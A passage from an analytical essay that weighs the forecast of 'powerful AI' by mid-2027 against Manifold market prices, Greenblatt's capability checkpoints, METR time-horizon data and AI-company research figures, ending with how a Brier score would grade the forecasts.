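The prices constrain what someone can consistently believe, even though they are not a strict upper limit. Amodei's February odds were at least 27% for mid-2027, and the market's were about 10%. Anyone who accepts both numbers must believe that, if powerful AI arrives by then, there is at least a 63% chance it won't count as AGI on Manifold in time. That is a lot to attribute to secrecy and strict moderators. A simpler explanation is that Amodei and the traders disagree about the technology.

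The before-2029 market gives a looser upper limit on the chance of powerful AI by June 2027, provided the only obstacle is a slow announcement or a slow decision about whether it counts. The market allows another 18 months for such delays. Its price was 29% in April 2026, which also includes the chance that AGI arrives only in late 2027 or 2028.

All these Manifold prices are from May 2026 or earlier, before many of the year's most striking AI results. If nothing but the date had changed since 9 May, the 9% estimate for mid-2027 would have fallen to about 7% by early December.

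## Testing the forecast against what AI can do

Market prices show only what traders expect. A more direct way to judge the forecast is to list what powerful AI would be able to do and see how close current systems come. Greenblatt tried this in November 2025 and gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

### Greenblatt's tests

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt started from Amodei's description, with its millions of fast copies, and inferred that powerful AI could take over three kinds of work:

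- AI research: the systems would advance AI with almost no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- Other science: in most relevant fields, they could do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, once they had the necessary context.
- Office work: they could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

AI systems wouldn't have to do all of this at once, since there might not be enough computing power. Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three at the start of July 2027. He treated AI research as the minimum because AI companies will automate their own work as soon as they can, and their employees will know whether it has worked. Outsiders might have to wait for evidence, though he expected it to come out fairly quickly.

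### Why he gave it 6%

Greenblatt based his main argument on a trend in "time horizons", a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length at which an AI's success rate fell to 50%. That length had doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt extrapolated it to 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at 80% success. He guessed that horizons on real engineering work inside AI companies were half as long, so an AI would fail half of its 8-hour tasks there, which is far from being able to run a research department.

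Greenblatt answered several objections to relying on the trend. One was that AI will speed up AI research well before it automates it. He agreed, but thought the effect would be small at first, because research also needs ideas and experiments. Even if engineers worked ten times faster, AI progress might be only about 70% faster. Another objection was that each doubling might come sooner than the last. For the forecast to come true that way, almost all of the acceleration would have had to happen within the next two doublings. A big algorithmic breakthrough could also make the forecast come true, but he thought those happened about once a decade.

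He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and now it looked likely to beat every benchmark anyone could name within a year or two. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

Even then, he thought powerful AI probably wouldn't arrive by early 2027. METR compares AI with decent engineers, not the best ones, and the last few missing skills might be the hardest to train. He thought one to four years could pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI.

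### Checkpoints for 2026

Greenblatt also worked out what 2026 should look like if the forecast was right. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and judged that it reaches powerful AI in September 2027. Real progress was about four months behind the scenario, and to meet the forecast, powerful AI had to arrive six months earlier, in March 2027. That left 17 months for progress that takes 27 months in the scenario, so he compressed that part of the timeline to about 60% of its length.

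| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI usually manages inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times | Tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two-week tasks; a production-ready inference stack (the software that runs a trained model) for a different type of chip |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
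| December 2026 | Engineering automated | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI research automated | Virtually all AI research |

Getting from 1.5 hours in October to two working weeks in June requires a doubling every six weeks. The period from March to June alone requires a doubling every four weeks.

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the March row, when engineers would work about 1.75 times faster and AI would complete tasks that take nearly a day. Even if the June row came true on time, he would have raised his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%.

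### How 2026 compares

AI beat Greenblatt's trend early on METR's benchmark. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark had few tasks that were long enough. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

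METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to roughly 125 hours by early December, or about 60 hours using Greenblatt's conversion to company work. That is a week and a half of work, which is far more than Greenblatt expected but far less than the many months the forecast required by September.

This extrapolation may overstate AI's abilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily after that, so some of the earlier doublings were easy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time fairly robust, but showed that errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of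 2.3 either way. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described measurement as increasingly difficult.

Figures from inside OpenAI are much less impressive. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks done without human help, twice the rate in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, less than half of what Greenblatt, the sceptic, had expected by December.

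Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80% success, where estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, while OpenAI's researchers hand over whatever they need done. They have also been delegating harder work as the agents improve, which would make OpenAI's figures understate progress. Still, the forecast is about doing a real job, so the company figures are probably the better guide.

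Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of the time at writing complex inference code, which bears directly on Greenblatt's June checkpoint. The checkpoint was a single self-contained project, so this isn't quite the same test, but that failure rate is hard to reconcile with AI that "usually" delivers a production-ready inference stack.

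The best evidence for the forecast comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings and puts this pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. If everything else kept the same lead, powerful AI would arrive around the middle of 2027, just about inside the forecast window.

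This speed-up is in AI progress as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the one in the checkpoints, which applies to engineers. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it has made progress at least 50% faster. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, engineers would have to work several times faster to achieve that, perhaps by as much as in the September checkpoint. At the low end of METR's range, the effect could be quite ordinary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which is right.

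Progress outside AI research has also been very fast. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the index, reported that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In mathematics, which Greenblatt's checkpoints did not cover, the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, December 2026).

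### Where Greenblatt changed his mind

Greenblatt revised his views in February and March 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. ("SWE" means software engineering.) He gave no new figure for powerful AI by early 2027.

AI's performance had surprised him on software whose quality it can easily check for itself. The AI writes a set of tests, then keeps improving the program until it passes, so a bad decision usually does little harm. With help from a system he built, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times those on METR's benchmark, and now thought the factor was around 20. Claude had also written a C compiler almost entirely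 by itself, which is close to one of his checkpoints for autumn.

On a hard problem in AI research, the same system made only a few days' progress, or slightly more than a week's. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. METR's November tests had a similar result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

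Differences in how easily work can be checked probably explain much of the conflicting evidence. A proof or a compiler is easy to check, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Greenblatt thought AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work alone. If he is right, the gap in judgment could remain after early 2027, even if AI's results in mathematics keep getting more impressive.

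He was open to changing his mind again. In the title of a later post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said he would bring his dates forward drastically if Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had really made the company's staff four times as productive. The "if" suggests he wasn't convinced that it had.

### Benchmarks at 99%, AGI at 3%

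Manifold's traders anticipated the benchmark results. The site's market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* has separate bets on many milestones. On 22 February 2026, traders gave a 72% chance that METR's 50% time horizon would exceed 40 hours during the year. In January, Cotra had put the chance at about 20%.

Other bets were about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, the top scores were 40.7% on its first three tiers and 18.8% on the fourth and hardest. On 19 April, Manifold traders put the chance of reaching 80% on the first three tiers in 2026 at 86%. By 16 June, that chance was 99%, the chance for the fourth tier was 98.9%, and the chance of a METR horizon above 20 hours was 96%. Yet the market probability of AGI before 2027 had fallen from 5% in February to 3% in May.

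These prices are consistent because an AI can pass a mathematics benchmark without being able to learn a job. If every AGI would pass the benchmark, a pass must be at least as likely as AGI, and it can be far more likely. A pass that traders already expect would also barely change the chance of AGI. Suppose AGI stands at 3% and a pass at 86%. On the same assumption, a certain pass would raise the chance of AGI only to 3% ÷ 86%, or about 3.5%.

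A pass that traders had thought unlikely could have moved the AGI price much more, though the approaching deadline was also pulling it down.

### Would today's AI count?

The answer for December 2026 depends on the rule.

| Rule | Does today's AI qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines | Probably not | Very strong in mathematics, but weak research judgment |
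| Anthropic: a remote worker's interfaces | Yes | Anthropic set no level of skill |
| Anthropic: autonomy over hours, days or weeks | Partly | Months of work on checkable software, but often not hours of research |
| Anthropic: control of physical equipment | Probably | A digital connection is enough |
| Greenblatt's three tests | No | People still direct AI research, and 41.3% of freelance projects isn't the vast majority of jobs |
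| An official announcement of AGI by Anthropic | No | Anthropic doesn't appear to have made one |
| Manifold's general AGI rules | Probably not | They require learning from experience |

Anthropic's own wording comes closest to YES. A generous judge could say that an AI that settles famous open problems has a Nobel laureate's intellect, and that Anthropic's submission never required good judgment about what to research. But the criterion covers "most disciplines", and there is much less evidence outside mathematics and software. NO seems the better answer for now, though it isn't obvious.

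Greenblatt's first test is hard to apply for a different reason. It depends on how fast AI research would go without people, and no company is likely to stop using human researchers to find out. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. That is good evidence that the test isn't met, but a company might keep people in those roles for safety even after AI could fill them.

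By June 2027 the rules could easily give different results. For example, an AI could do 90% of freelance projects well and make discoveries in several sciences, but still be unable to remember the previous month's work. It might satisfy Anthropic's four properties and pass Greenblatt's test for office work, but fail his test for AI research. Manifold's AGI market would probably resolve NO, and a bet on an announcement would depend on what Anthropic announced.

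### What one result would prove

If a judge does reach a verdict, the Brier score is a common way to grade the forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. The 50% here is Greenblatt's working figure for Anthropic, which never published a number.

| Forecast | Score if NO | Score if YES |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
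| Greenblatt, 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 |

A 50% forecast gets the same score whether the answer is YES or NO. Greenblatt's forecast scores much better than that if the answer is NO and much worse if it is YES. On average, his scores better if the true chance of YES is below 28%.

A NO resolution is weak evidence about who understood AI better. Greenblatt gave NO a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%, so someone who began by trusting both forecasts equally should end up only about 65% in favour of Greenblatt's. After a YES, the same person should be about 89% in favour of Anthropic's. Greenblatt made a similar point, writing that a well-calibrated 50% forecast often turns out wrong, though he also thought Anthropic should say so plainly if this one does.

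The checkpoints provide more evidence than a single verdict on the forecast would. On the company figures, AI fell far short of the June and September checkpoints, which is evidence against steady progress to powerful AI by March 2027. But the misses aren't independent, since an AI that is behind in June will usually be behind in September too. And as of November 2025, Greenblatt knew of no checkpoints from Anthropic for early 2026 beyond Amodei's predictions about code, so most of the missed checkpoints were his reconstruction of what the company must have expected.
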